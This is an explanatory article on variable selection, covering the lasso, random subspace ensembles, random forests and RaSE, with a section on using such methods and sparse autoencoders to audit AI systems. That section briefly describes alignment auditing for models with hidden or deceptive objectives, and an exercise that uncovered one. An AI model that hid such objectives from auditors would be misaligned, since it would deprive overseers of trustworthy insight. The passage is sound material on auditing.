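# Random subspace ensembles and stability selection for choosing variables, and their use in auditing AI systems

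## What does it mean to select variables, and why would an auditor of AI want to?

Variable selection is the task of finding, among many recorded quantities, the few that help to predict or explain an outcome. A doctor may have thousands of gene measurements for each patient and want the handful that distinguish cancer from healthy tissue. A small change in the data can change which variables some selection procedures choose. Random subspace ensembles and stability selection are meant to give steadier answers by running a procedure many times. A random subspace ensemble fits many models, each on a random subset of the variables, and combines them. Stability selection runs a selection procedure on many random halves of the data and keeps the variables that come up often. Auditors of AI systems now face a similar problem, in which the variables may be numbers inside a neural network.

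### The problem and its two errors

The data form a table. Each of its n rows is an observation, such as a patient. Each of its p columns is a variable, a quantity that somebody defined before the analysis and then measured. Another column holds the response, y, which the analyst wants to predict or explain. Textbook regression has many more rows than columns. *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* (Guyon and Elisseeff, 2003) describes typical gene studies as having fewer than 100 patients and between 6,000 and 60,000 variables. With p so far above n, a linear model can usually reproduce the recorded responses exactly, whatever they are, so a good fit is not evidence that the model is right. To make progress, the analyst has to assume that few of the variables matter. Trying every subset to find those few is impractical, because p variables have 2^p subsets, which is more than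 two trillion for just 41 variables.

A false positive is a selected variable that has nothing to do with the response, and a false negative is a variable that matters but isn't selected. Suppose that none of 10,000 genes is connected with a disease, and that an analyst keeps every gene that passes a test with a 5% false positive rate. About 500 genes will pass. A stricter test would shorten the list, but when some genes do matter, it would also miss more of those with weak effects. False positives are the greater problem for a laboratory that will spend months on each selected gene, whereas false negatives are usually worse for someone screening a system for a hidden danger.

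### Relevance and interaction

Selecting the variables that matter requires a definition of "matter". *Irrelevant Features and the Subset Selection Problem* (John, Kohavi and Pfleger, 1994) showed that the definitions then in use gave odd results on a very small example, and proposed two degrees of relevance, strong and weak. *Random Subspace with Trees for Feature Selection Under Memory Constraints* (Sutera, Châtel and colleagues, 2017) states the definitions compactly. A variable X is relevant if there is some set B of other variables, possibly empty, such that X adds information about y beyond what B provides. It is marginally relevant if B can be empty, meaning that X on its own is related to y. It is strongly relevant if X still adds information when B contains all the other variables, so nothing else in the table can replace it. A relevant variable that is not strongly relevant is weakly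 relevant.

Marginal and strong relevance are easy to confuse, but a variable can have either without the other. For example, let a and b be the results of tossing two fair coins (1 for heads, 0 for tails), and let y be their exclusive-or, which is 1 when the coins differ and 0 when they match.

| a | b | y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Someone who sees either coin flip alone can only guess y at even odds, but someone who sees both knows y for certain. So both flips are strongly relevant, though neither is marginally relevant.

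In all four rows, y = a + b − 2ab. The product term is an interaction, an effect of two or more variables that is not the sum of their separate effects. If the second coin is fair, averaging over it replaces b with ½ and gives a + ½ − a = ½, so the interaction exactly cancels the effect of a. If the second coin instead lands heads with probability q, the average is q + (1 − 2q)a, which depends on a unless q is exactly ½. When q is close to ½, though, that dependence is faint and still hard to find among thousands of variables. Guyon and Elisseeff use the exclusive-or to warn against the common shortcut of discarding variables that look useless on their own before fitting anything more elaborate.

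Sutera and colleagues define the degree of a relevant variable as the size of the smallest B that makes it informative. Marginally relevant variables have degree 0, and each of the two coins has degree 1. If y records whether the number of heads among five fair coins is odd, each coin has degree 4, because knowing any four of the flips still leaves a 50% chance that the number is odd.

The example that John and colleagues used adds a third coin, which plays no part, and two redundant columns that record the second and third coins with heads and tails swapped. The first coin is strongly relevant. The second coin and its swapped copy are only weakly relevant, because either can stand in for the other, and the third coin and its copy are irrelevant. An analyst who wants to predict y needs the first coin and only one version of the second, while one who wants every variable connected with y needs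 the first coin and both versions of the second. A method can be good at one of these tasks and poor at the other.

### The lasso and the decision tree

Both kinds of ensemble need a base method, the procedure that they run again and again. Two base methods come up constantly.

The lasso, which Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, introduced, fits a linear model while putting a price on the size of its coefficients. In the form that Tibshirani and Wasserman, in *A Closer Look at Sparse Regression*, use, it finds the coefficients β₁, …, βₚ that minimise

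½ Σᵢ (yᵢ − Σⱼ xᵢⱼβⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ |βⱼ|

where xᵢⱼ is the value of variable j in observation i. The first sum measures how badly the model fits, the second measures the total size of the coefficients, and the analyst sets the price λ. The useful property is that some coefficients come out exactly zero; the variables with non-zero coefficients are the selected ones. For uncorrelated variables on a suitable common scale the rule is simple: take the ordinary least-squares coefficient, move it towards zero by λ, and set it to zero if it was smaller than λ to begin with. Ridge regression, an older method that penalises squared coefficients, shrinks them but hardly ever reaches zero. In Tibshirani's own example, eight clinical measurements served to explain the level of prostate specific antigen in men awaiting surgery, and the lasso kept three of them: cancer volume, prostate weight, and whether the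 cancer had invaded the seminal vesicles. On the two coins it would typically keep nothing, since the best straight-line fit has zero slope in both, unless the analyst adds the product ab as a column. For 10,000 variables there are about 50 million such products.

A decision tree splits cases into groups, using one variable at each split, and makes a prediction for each final group. Variables that aren't used in any split drop out, so fitting the tree also selects variables. Trees can also express interactions, because the second split may depend on the result of the first. A tree that splits on one coin and then the other gets the exclusive-or right every time. Such a tree is harder to grow, because the usual algorithm is greedy: it chooses whichever split most reduces the mixture of responses in the resulting groups. Splitting first on either coin reduces nothing, so the algorithm can instead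 choose an irrelevant variable that looks slightly useful by chance. John and colleagues tested this with ten binary variables, five of which determined the response through an odd-or-even rule. The tree was wrong on half of the test cases, which is no better than guessing. When they removed variables one at a time, keeping the removals that helped, the error fell to zero. In another of their data sets, the algorithm split first on a variable that agreed with the response 75% of the time, which made the tree worse than it would have been without that variable.

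A single run of either method also doesn't show how far to trust each entry on its list. Tibshirani refitted the prostate model to 200 resampled versions of the data. Of the three selected variables, the middle 90% of the refitted coefficients excluded zero for cancer volume and seminal vesicle invasion, but included it for prostate weight. Selection frequency, the share of runs in which a method selects a variable, expresses this kind of check as a number. In theory, a single run of the lasso finds exactly the right variables under certain conditions, but Tibshirani and Wasserman consider these even less believable than a weaker condition that they call "unlikely to hold in any real problem".

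### Selecting variables and making new ones

Another way to shorten a table is to combine its columns into fewer new ones. Principal component analysis finds the weighted combination of the variables that varies most across the observations, then the combination that varies most at right angles to the first, and so on, and the analyst keeps the first few. Each component usually mixes all the original variables. *A Randomized Subspace-based Approach for Dimensionality Reduction and Important Variable Selection* (Bo, Hwangbo and colleagues, 2021), which analyses 41 material properties of a layered plate, calls such components "artificial". An engineer who learns that the yield stress of the aluminium matters can order a different alloy, but a component that mixes 41 properties doesn't identify a single property to change. Computing it also still requires all 41 measurements.

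A second difference is that principal component analysis does not use the response, y, so a component that accounts for much of the variation in the data may be useless for explaining the response. Guyon and Elisseeff separate two goals for constructed columns, reconstructing the data and predicting the response, and principal component analysis serves the first.

### Activations, directions and sparse autoencoders

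A neural network computes its output in layers. For a given input, each unit of a layer, or neuron, produces a number called its activation, and the layer's activations form a vector h with d entries. The activations for many inputs form another table, with inputs as rows and neurons as columns. Nobody chose what these columns stand for. They result from training, and a single neuron often responds strongly to several concepts that seem unrelated to a human, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains.

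Researchers therefore look for concepts along directions. A direction is a list of d weights, one for each neuron. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results gives a number meant to measure how strongly the concept is present. For example, in a layer of two neurons, a text about dogs might add (1, 1) to the activations and a text that asks a question might add (1, −1). The first neuron responds equally to both, so its activation alone is no use for distinguishing them, but the weights (1, 1) give 2 for the dog text and 0 for the question.

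Two neurons have room for only two directions at right angles, and a language model presumably needs far more concepts than it has neurons in a layer. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed in small artificial networks that training can produce overlapping directions, which fit more concepts into a layer than it has dimensions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, describe the resulting interference, in which reading off one concept also picks up some of the others that are present. This interference is tolerable when few concepts are present at once. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, proved that if at most k of m concepts are active in any text, a number of neurons proportional to k² log m is enough to store them all and to read each one with a weighted sum, up to a small error. The number of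 concepts can therefore grow exponentially with the width of the layer. The theorem shows what is possible, but it remains a hypothesis that real language models store their concepts along directions, and that these directions overlap. Barez and colleagues find evidence on both sides, since simple weighted sums recover many concepts but some representations are clearly not linear.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train to list the directions. It has two parts. The encoder turns an activation vector h into a much longer vector z, most of whose entries are zero. The decoder multiplies each entry of z by a direction from a learned dictionary D and adds up the results, to give Dz, an approximation of h. In the standard version, training minimises the average of

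‖h − Dz‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|

over a large collection of inputs. The penalty is the one in the lasso, and it does the same work. Where the lasso explains a response with a few columns of a table, the autoencoder explains an activation vector with a few directions from its dictionary. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), an application to the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, describes the outcome in just these terms, as a small set of active features out of a large pool. Each direction, together with its activation on each input, is an SAE feature. To give it a name, people or other language models read the inputs on which it is most active and look for what they share.

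The columns in a lasso problem are measured variables, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary by training to reconstruct h. Like principal component analysis, it constructs new columns without reference to a response. Whether these columns are good enough to select from is an open question, and Shi and colleagues point out that a feature people can describe well in words may not be one the network uses.

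### What an auditor might ask

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines an audit broadly, as a systematic check by a qualified party of what an organisation does and claims. Variable selection concerns only the part of this that examines a trained AI system to find out what it relies on, or whether it has hidden faults. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) gives the example of COMPAS, a risk score for defendants in the American justice system, in which outside analyses reported bias against defendants of colour. Alignment auditing, a more recent kind, looks for hidden or deceptive objectives in a model. *AI Deception* (2025) divides alignment auditing techniques into searching the training data, questioning the model, and inspecting its weights or activations.

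How much an auditor can find out depends on access. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) distinguishes black-box access, where the auditor can only send inputs and observe outputs, from white-box access, where the auditor can also inspect the weights and activations. The auditor may also get documents, code and data. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) cites an exercise in which a team with the weights and the training data uncovered a model's hidden objective and a team with only black-box access did not. Because the first team also had the training data, the result does not show that it succeeded by looking inside the model.

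One reason an auditor selects variables is to find out which inputs a system uses. For a risk score, the variables are the recorded facts about each defendant, and the response is the score, not what the defendant later did. Black-box access can be enough for this. It also lets the auditor change one input, hold the rest fixed and see whether the score changes, which is rarely possible in a gene study. This test distinguishes an input the system uses from one that is only correlated with it in the records.

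The other question is which internal features drive a given behaviour, such as refusing a request. Methods that answer the first question, usually called input attribution, do not answer this one because, as Barez and colleagues observe, knowing which inputs matter does not reveal how the model processes them. Here each row of the table is a prompt, each column holds the activation of one SAE feature, and the response records whether the model refused. The dictionary may run to millions of features, while the auditor may have only a few hundred relevant prompts, so p exceeds n by even more than in the gene studies. A short list of features would give the auditor something to read and test. A feature's relevance does not show that it drives refusals, because it can track them closely across all the prompts and play no part in producing them. To rule that out, the auditor has to change the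 feature's activation and watch what the model does.

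## How does Ho's random subspace method work?

Tin Kam Ho, a researcher at Bell Laboratories, developed the random subspace method to make decision trees predict better. A tree that keeps splitting until every final group contains a single class classifies all its training data correctly, but it often does much worse on new cases. The usual remedy was pruning, which cuts back the most specific branches and gives up some accuracy on the training data. In *The Random Subspace Method for Constructing Decision Forests*, Ho (1998) instead combined many unpruned trees, each trained on a different random subset of the variables.

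### The procedure

1. Draw a random subset of the p variables. In the main experiments Ho drew half of them.
2. Project all the training cases onto this subset, by setting every other variable to the same constant in every case. For an ordinary decision tree this amounts to deleting the other columns.
3. Grow a tree on the projected data until each final group, or leaf, contains only one class.
4. Return to step 1 and repeat until there are enough trees, for example 100.

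To classify a new case x, the forest sends it down every tree. In tree j it arrives at some leaf vⱼ(x), and the tree's estimate of the probability of class c is the share of that leaf's training cases that belong to c. With T trees, the forest's score for class c is the average

g_c(x) = (1/T) Σⱼ P(c | vⱼ(x))

and the forest chooses the class with the highest score. Since nearly every leaf of a full tree holds a single class, nearly every term is 0 or 1, and the average is in effect a vote. If 62 of 100 trees put a case in class A, class A scores 0.62.

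With 180 variables, there are more than 10⁵² ways to choose half of them, so the method can grow a vast number of different trees. The trees don't depend on one another, so a computer can grow them in parallel.

### Why the trees disagree

Suppose a hospital records age, blood pressure, weight and cholesterol, and one tree trains on age and blood pressure alone. If a new patient matches an earlier patient on those two variables, the tree gives both the same class, however much they differ in weight and cholesterol. A second tree, trained on weight and cholesterol, may match the new patient with a different earlier patient. Both trees classify all the earlier patients correctly, but they generalize differently to new patients, so they tend to make different mistakes.

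Combining them helps to the extent that the mistakes differ. Take three trees that each classify 80% of cases correctly into one of two classes. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. If all three are wrong on the same cases, the vote is right 80% of the time and the extra trees achieve nothing. For numerical predictions there is a textbook formula, which Liu and Mazumder (2024), in *Randomization Can Reduce Both Bias and Variance*, quote. If each of B trees has variance σ² and any two have correlation γ, their average has variance

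γσ² + (1 − γ)σ²/B

More trees shrink only the second term. To shrink the first, the trees have to be less alike.

The drawback is that a tree's selected variables may not be enough to separate the classes. Two training cases of different classes can have identical values on those variables, as in the exclusive-or example when a tree has only one of the two coins. Ho therefore advises caution with datasets that have very few variables, and suggests first adding columns such as the sums, differences and products of pairs of variables.

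### Ho's experiments

Ho first tested the method on four public data sets from Statlog, a benchmark collection. Each forest had 100 trees, each grown by a standard program, C4.5, on a random half of the variables. Ho compared these forests with single C4.5 trees, pruned and unpruned, and with two kinds of forest that vary the training cases instead of the variables. Bootstrapping, also known as bagging, trains each tree on a sample drawn with replacement from the training cases. Boosting builds trees one after another and gives more weight to the cases that earlier trees got wrong.

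The random subspace forests were more accurate on the test data than single trees, though the gain was small on "shuttle", which has only nine variables. They also did better than the bootstrapped and boosted forests, even though those forests sometimes had more accurate individual trees.

To find out whether this was because the trees differed more, Ho defined tree agreement as the probability that two trees put a case in the same class. Ho estimated it as the share of test cases on which two trees agree, averaged over all 4,950 pairs of trees in a forest. Training cases would be useless because fully grown trees agree on all of them.

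| Data set | Variables | Training cases | Agreement: random subspaces | Agreement: bootstrapping | Agreement: boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dna | 180 | 2,000 | 0.754 | 0.908 | 0.897 |
| letter | 16 | 15,000 | 0.660 | 0.820 | 0.799 |
| satimage | 36 | 4,435 | 0.823 | 0.829 | 0.821 |
| shuttle | 9 | 43,500 | 0.993 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

On "dna" and "letter", the subspace trees agreed much less often than the other trees, as the explanation requires. On "satimage" they agreed about as often as the others, so lower agreement cannot fully explain the better result there. The measure is also crude because it counts the cases that both trees get right. Two trees that are each right 99% of the time must agree on at least 98% of cases, even if they never make the same mistake.

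Ho tested the size of the subset on "dna", using 12, 23, 45, 90 or 135 of the 180 variables and eight ways of splitting. These forests differed somewhat from those in the first experiment, because they had 50 trees and drew a new subset at every split. Half the variables gave the best accuracy, or close to it, with all eight ways of splitting, but the preference for half rests on this one data set. With C4.5's way of choosing splits, agreement between trees rose from 0.707 for 12 variables to 0.885 for 135. Disagreement alone was not enough to make a forest accurate. Trees that split the cases by unsupervised clustering agreed least, but they were individually so much weaker that their forests were worse too. Ho left open how best to balance the accuracy of the trees against the differences between them.

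The last experiment used 14 data sets, each split at random into halves for training and testing. The forests beat single trees on every set. Random subspaces did better than bootstrapping and boosting on some sets, about as well on others and worse on the rest. They did well on "letter", which had 20,000 cases in this experiment, and on "splice", which had 60 variables, but badly on sets with eight or nine variables and fewer than 1,500 cases.

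Ho concluded from this pattern that the method works best when there are many, partly redundant variables, as in image recognition. If several variables carry much the same information, a random half of all the variables will usually include at least one of them, so a tree can still predict well without the other half. Ho inferred the role of redundancy from the data sets on which the method did best, without measuring redundancy itself.

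### Later tests

Banfield, Hall and colleagues (2007), in *A Comparison of Decision Tree Ensemble Creation Techniques*, ran a stricter comparison on 57 data sets, including Ho's, with 1,000 trees per forest and tests of statistical significance. In ten-fold cross-validation, where each tenth of the data in turn serves as the test set, random subspaces were significantly better than bagging on six data sets and significantly worse on ten. The two methods' average ranks did not differ significantly.

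The individual cases fit Ho's conclusion better than the totals do. On "zip", a character recognition problem with 256 variables, random subspaces beat bagging. One of the clear failures was a chess problem whose six variables are the row and column of each of three pieces. None of these variables can replace another, so a tree given one king's position but only the rook's column lacks information it needs. Ho's comparison of the two methods on 392 two-class problems, in *A Data Complexity Analysis of Comparative Advantages of Decision Forest Construction* (2002), suggests other influences as well. Bagging did better when training cases were sparse, and random subspaces did better when the classes were compact and had smooth boundaries. On some problems, both easy and difficult, neither method improved on a single classifier.

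### From stochastic discrimination to random forests

The method grew out of a mathematical theory that Kleinberg introduced in *Stochastic discrimination* (1990). Kleinberg's idea was to draw simple regions of the data space at random, such as large rectangles, and keep those that contain a larger share of one class than of another. Each region is a very poor classifier, but an average of many can be a good one. *An Overtraining-Resistant Stochastic Modeling Method for Pattern Recognition* (Kleinberg, 1996) reports that, on an artificial three-class problem, two regions classified 44% of test cases correctly, and combining more eventually raised this to 99%.

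The theory sets three conditions. Each region must favour some class, the regions together must cover all training cases of a class equally often, and they must work the same way on new cases as on training cases. Ho (2006), in *Symmetries from Uniform Space Covering in Stochastic Discrimination*, explains that even coverage is the hardest condition to meet, and that fully grown trees meet it automatically because every training case falls in exactly one leaf of each tree. Each leaf contains training cases of only one class, so the trees also meet the first condition. Ho used random subspaces to work towards the third, by making the trees generalise differently.

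Ho first tried this in *Random Decision Forests* (1995), on images of handwritten digits. Ho trained each tree on 100 or 200 variables, chosen from 400 pixels or from a set of 852 variables that also included combinations of neighbouring pixels. Accuracy rose almost steadily as the forest grew, and was still rising at 40 trees in the longest run. Ho also remarked that the subset could change from one split to the next within a tree. Amit and Geman (1997) did this in *Shape Quantization and Recognition with Randomized Trees*, where each split tried only a small random sample of yes-or-no questions about the shapes in an image, because the supply of possible questions was practically unlimited.

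Breiman (2001), in *Random Forests*, cites Ho's method and credits Amit and Geman with the starting point for his own, which combines random variables at each split with bagging. The three kinds of forest differ in what they randomise:

| Method | Training cases for each tree | Variables available to each tree |
|---|---|---|
| Bagging | A random sample drawn with replacement | All of them, at every split |
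| Random subspaces, as in Ho's C4.5 experiments | All of them | One random subset for the whole tree |
| Random forest | A random sample drawn with replacement | A new random subset at every split |

A tree in a random forest can therefore use any of the variables, whereas each of Ho's C4.5 trees can use only those in its subset. Random forests need trees as their base method, because they redraw the subset of variables at each split and other methods have no splits. Bagging and random subspaces work with any base method. *EnsembleSHAP* (2026) describes defences against attacks on AI systems. In these defences, a classifier makes predictions from random subsets of the words in a text, and the system combines the predictions.

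Breiman also made the trade-off between accuracy and disagreement precise. Let s, the strength, be the average margin by which the trees' votes for the right class exceed those for its closest rival, and let ρ be the average correlation between trees. If s is positive, the forest's error rate is at most

ρ(1 − s²)/s²

One test used artificial data with ten classes and 1,000 variables, each carrying very little information. With 25 candidate variables at each split, single trees misclassified 60% of cases and the forest misclassified 2.8%. The trees had a strength of 0.28 and a correlation of 0.065, and for those values the formula guarantees only that the error is below 77%. Breiman expected the bound to be loose and used it as a guide to building accurate forests, which need strong trees with little correlation between them.

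Random choice of variables can also expose effects that other variables hide. In a simulation by Liu and Mazumder, one variable had a broad effect on the response and a second mattered only in a narrow band of its values. Bagged trees tended to split on the first variable and miss the second one's effect. When each split was limited to a random half of the variables, some splits had to use the second, and the error on test data fell by 37%.

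Drawing random subsets of variables does not always help. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *When do Random Forests work?*, compared random forests with bagging in simulations. Forests tended to do better when the variables were correlated, which fits Ho's view of redundancy. Bagging tended to do better when many variables were irrelevant, unless the variables were also correlated. Variable selection problems often have many irrelevant variables, and a random draw may then miss all the useful ones. For example, if only 5 of 1,000 variables matter, a draw of ten has about a 5% chance of including any of them.

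### Prediction without selection

Ho's 1998 paper is about prediction, and its method does not select variables. It draws them without regard to the response, so in a forest of 100 trees that are each given half the variables, every variable is available to about 50 trees whether or not it is useful. The forest predicts a class for each new case but does not list the variables that mattered. The redundancy that helps the forest predict would make such a list harder to compile, because importance would be divided among variables that can replace one another.

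The trees do at least use the original columns, unlike methods that first mix them into components. *RaSE* (2020), a later random subspace method, notes that this offers a direct way to rank variables. Breiman had already tried one way of ranking them in random forests, which was to shuffle one variable's values among the cases that a tree did not train on and measure how much the forest's error rose. In one test, he predicted the party of each of 435 members of the US Congress from their votes on 16 issues. Shuffling the votes on one issue tripled the error, and a forest that used only that issue was wrong 4.3% of the time, about the same as with all 16. Breiman called the approach "only a beginning", and he gave no rule for how many of the top-ranked variables to keep.

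## How do random subsets find variables that matter only in combination?

A variable that matters only in combination with others is useless to a model that lacks those other variables. A random subspace ensemble can therefore find a group of such variables only if some of its subsets contain the whole group. Random subsets include both members of a pair often enough, but the number of subsets needed grows very quickly with the size of the group. Some methods need fewer subsets because they use the results from earlier ones.

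### Counting subsets

Draw q of the p variables at random. The chance that the subset contains one particular variable is q/p. If it does, q − 1 places remain for the other p − 1 variables, so the chance that it also contains a second particular variable is (q − 1)/(p − 1), and so on. The chance of containing k particular variables is therefore

q/p × (q − 1)/(p − 1) × … × (q − k + 1)/(p − k + 1) ≈ (q/p)^k

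where the approximation holds if k is much smaller than q. The average number of draws until the whole group first appears is the inverse of this, about (p/q)^k. With 10,000 variables and subsets of 100, the averages are:

| Size of the group | Average number of subsets until one contains it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 10,100 |
| 3 | about 1 million |
| 4 | about 106 million |
| 5 | about 11 billion |

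These are averages, so some runs take longer. An analyst needs about 30,000 subsets to have a 95% chance of drawing a particular pair at least once.

Larger subsets are much more likely to contain a whole group. With 1,000 variables in each subset instead of 100, a given group of four appears together about once in 10,000 draws. Ho drew half of the variables, and at that ratio a quarter of all subsets contain a given pair and about 3% contain a given group of five. But half of 10,000 variables is 5,000, nearly all of them irrelevant, and the base method has to pick out the group among them, which is easier in a smaller subset.

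Small subsets also waste most of the computation. With p = 10,000 variables, ten of them relevant, and subsets of q = 50, Sutera and colleagues calculate that 95% of the trees receive no relevant variable and so predict no better than chance.

### What trees on random subsets can find

A random subset must contain the whole group of variables, and the model must also detect the group's effect. Sutera and colleagues showed that whether trees detect it depends on a variable's degree, the smallest number of other variables that must be known before that variable becomes informative.

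The simplest case is the totally randomized tree. It chooses the variable for each split at random, without using the response, makes one branch for each value of that variable, and continues until it has used every variable in its subset. Each split either reduces how mixed the responses are within the resulting groups or leaves it unchanged. The importance of a variable X is the total reduction from splits on X, weighted by the share of cases that reach each split and averaged over all the trees.

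Louppe and colleagues found in 2013 what this importance converges to as the data and the number of trees grow without limit. For subsets of size q it is

Imp(X) = Σₖ wₖ Σ_B I(X; y | B)

The first sum runs over k from 0 to q − 1, and the second over all sets B of k variables other than X. I(X; y | B) is the information that X adds about y when B is known. The weight wₖ is the probability that a tree tests exactly the variables in B and then X. Since there are C(p, k) sets of k variables, and p − k variables that could come next, wₖ = 1/[C(p, k)(p − k)].

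None of the terms can be negative, so the importance is above zero exactly when some set of at most q − 1 other variables makes X informative, that is, when the degree of X is below q. With unlimited data and trees, totally randomized trees on random subsets of size q therefore find all the relevant variables of degree below q and no others. For the two coins, which have degree 1, subsets of two variables are enough. If y records whether the number of heads among five coins is odd, the subsets need at least five variables.

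This result describes what the ensemble finds eventually, not how long it takes. If the two coins are among 10,000 variables, an ensemble that draws random subsets of two would eventually find them, but only about one subset in 50 million contains both.

Unlimited data is a strong assumption too. In a finite sample, even an irrelevant variable almost always appears to carry a little information, so a rule that keeps every variable with positive importance would soon keep everything. In their experiments, Sutera and colleagues added a column of artificial noise. They kept a variable only if at least ten trees had used it and it had scored higher than the noise column in at least 95% of those trees. They say this test needs improvement. Variables of high degree also take a lot of data to detect, since ten yes-or-no variables split the observations into 1,024 groups.

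### Masking

Ordinary trees compare several candidate variables at each split and use the best one, which can hide relevant variables. For example, let X₁ be a laboratory test for a disease and X₂ a handwritten copy of its results with some errors. X₂ helps predict the disease on its own, but it adds nothing once X₁ is known. A tree that always chooses the better split uses X₁ first, so X₂ has zero importance even though it is relevant. Sutera and colleagues call this masking.

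Random subsets partly undo X₁'s masking of X₂, because a tree can use X₂ when its subset contains X₂ but not X₁. This doesn't work if the subsets are so large that nearly all of them contain X₁.

Masking does not affect strongly relevant variables, which still add information when all the others are known. Sutera and colleagues proved that, if a subset has room for all the relevant variables, the ensemble finds every strongly relevant one no matter how many candidates the trees compare at each split. This is because some trees test the variable last, and even there it makes the responses less mixed. Both coins in the exclusive-or are strongly relevant, so the theorem covers them. The theorem is consistent with the experiment by John and colleagues, in which a greedy tree failed completely on an odd-or-even rule, because the theorem assumes unlimited data. With unlimited data, no irrelevant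 variable looks useful by chance, so all the variables that are useless at a given split tie at exactly zero. The tree then chooses among them at random and sometimes starts with the right one.

One random candidate per split therefore suits an analyst who wants every relevant variable, while more candidates bring the result closer to a smallest sufficient set, which includes X₁ but not its copy.

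### Keeping the variables already found

The random subspace method draws each subset of variables independently of earlier results. Sutera and colleagues proposed a sequential version that reserves a share α of each new subset for variables already identified as relevant in earlier trees and fills the rest at random. Setting α = 0 gives the ordinary method.

How much this helps depends on how the variables rely on one another. In a chain, X₁ is informative alone, X₂ is informative once X₁ is known, X₃ once both are known, and so on. In a group like the coins in an odd-or-even rule, no variable is informative until all the others are present. In a third arrangement, every variable is informative alone. The table gives the expected number of trees needed to find all the relevant variables, with p = 10,000 and q = 100. The last column is for α = 1, which keeps as many found variables as the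 subset can hold.

| Arrangement | Relevant variables | Fresh subsets | Keeping found variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 2 | 10,100 | 200 |
| Chain | 3 | over 1 million | 301 |
| Chain | 5 | over 10 billion | 506 |
| Informative only when all are present | 2 | 30,300 | 10,302 |
| Informative only when all are present | 3 | 5 million | 1 million |
| Each informative alone | 10 | 291 | 312 |
| Each informative alone | 90 | 506 | 2,797 |

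When three variables form a chain, keeping each one once it is found greatly reduces the number of trees needed. If every tree draws a fresh random subset, it takes about 100 × 101 × 102 trees, or roughly a million, to get one subset that contains all three variables. The sequential method takes about 100 trees to find X₁ and keeps it, then takes about 100 more to find X₂ and another 100 to find X₃, for a total of about 300.

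When no variable is informative until the group is complete, the sequential method has no first discovery to keep, so it must draw the whole group by chance once, as the ordinary method must. It saves time only afterwards, because the calculation assumes that each tree identifies only one member of the group. Ordinary trees can identify several at once, so both figures are too high, though Sutera and colleagues expect the comparison between them to hold. When every variable is informative alone, the kept variables only take up space in the subset. This matters little with ten relevant variables but a lot with 90, which nearly fill it.

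Sutera and colleagues show that chains are guaranteed if every combination of values is possible and the data satisfy a condition called composition. Composition means that if y is unrelated to each of two sets of variables, it is also unrelated to the two sets taken together. Jointly normal variables and responses satisfy this condition. The exclusive-or violates it, because y is unrelated to either coin alone but completely determined by the two together. Composition therefore rules out cases in which variables have an effect only as a group, so an analyst who suspects such a group can't rely on the sequential method to find it quickly.

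In a test on artificial data with 50,000 variables, 20 of them relevant, the sequential method recovered the relevant variables better than fresh subsets did, with either 250 or 2,500 variables per tree. Sutera and colleagues also compared predictive accuracy on 13 classification problems. When each subset held a tenth of the variables and half of its places were reserved, the sequential method was significantly more accurate on seven problems and significantly less accurate on one.

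Reserving all the space in each subset for variables already found can greatly reduce accuracy. On the "isolet" dataset, which has 617 variables, subsets of 1% hold only six. Once the method has found six variables, they can fill every later subset and leave no room to test others. Accuracy was 91% with fresh subsets, 90% with half the space reserved, and 34% with all of it reserved.

### RaSE

Ye Tian and Yang Feng dealt with the useless subsets differently. Their random subspace ensemble, or RaSE, discards most subsets and keeps only the best of each batch. They introduced it as a classifier in *RaSE*, and in a second paper, also titled *RaSE*, they used it to rank variables:

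1. Draw B₁ groups of B₂ random subsets. To draw a subset, choose its size at random between 1 and a maximum D, then choose that many variables at random.
2. Score every subset with some criterion, such as the prediction error of a model that uses only those variables.
3. Keep the subset with the best score in each group.
4. Rank the variables by selection frequency, the share of the B₁ kept subsets that contain them.

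Unlike in Ho's method, a variable's frequency depends on the response, because a variable that improves the score makes a subset more likely to be kept. If D = 1, each subset contains a single variable, and the procedure becomes an ordinary ranking of individual variables.

B₁ determines how precisely the selection frequencies are measured, and in theory it only has to grow faster than the logarithm of the number of signals (the variables the method is meant to find). B₂ determines whether a group of subsets is likely to include a good one, so the earlier count (p/q)^k applies here too. In the first paper, a good subset had to contain all the signals at once. With p* signals, B₂ must then be much larger than ((p − p* + 1)/D)^p*, which is about 100 million for four signals among 1,000 variables with D = 10.

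The second paper needs far fewer subsets, because a kept subset no longer has to contain every signal. Its central notion is the detection complexity of a signal j, which is the smallest number d such that, for some set of d variables including j, every subset containing the whole set scores better than every subset with fewer than d signals, by more than random error in the scores could explain. The definition also allows for a few irrelevant variables that look useful because they are correlated with signals. A signal that improves the score on its own has detection complexity 1, and one that helps only together with one other variable has detection complexity 2.

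If every signal is detectable at complexity d, a sufficient number of subsets per group is of the order

B₂ ≍ (p/D)^d

where the symbol ≍ means "equal up to a constant factor". Detection complexity resembles degree plus one, but there is an important difference. Degree depends only on how the variables and the response are related, whereas detection complexity depends on the criterion as well. If the criterion is the fit of a straight-line model, no number of subsets will reveal the two coins.

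Under these conditions, Tian and Feng prove sure screening, meaning that the probability that the top of the ranking contains all the signals approaches 1 as the data grow. To see how long a list is enough, suppose each signal appears in a kept subset with probability at least c. With enough groups, its selection frequency will then be above c/α, for any α greater than 1. Each kept subset has at most D variables, so all the selection frequencies add up to at most D, and no more than αD/c variables can have a frequency that high. A list of that length therefore contains every signal. The theorem doesn't limit how many of the other variables on the list are false positives. Under a stronger result, every signal ranks above every irrelevant variable, but the explicit values of B₂ that Tian and Feng derive for it apply only when d = 1, which excludes variables that matter only in combination.

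RaSE also has an iterative version, which gives each variable a weight after the first round. The weight is the variable's selection frequency if that is above C₀/log p, where C₀ is a constant, and the small value C₀/p otherwise. The next round draws variables with probabilities proportional to these weights. Variables selected often in the first round then appear more often, as in the sequential method of Sutera and colleagues, but RaSE reserves no places for them and excludes no variable permanently.

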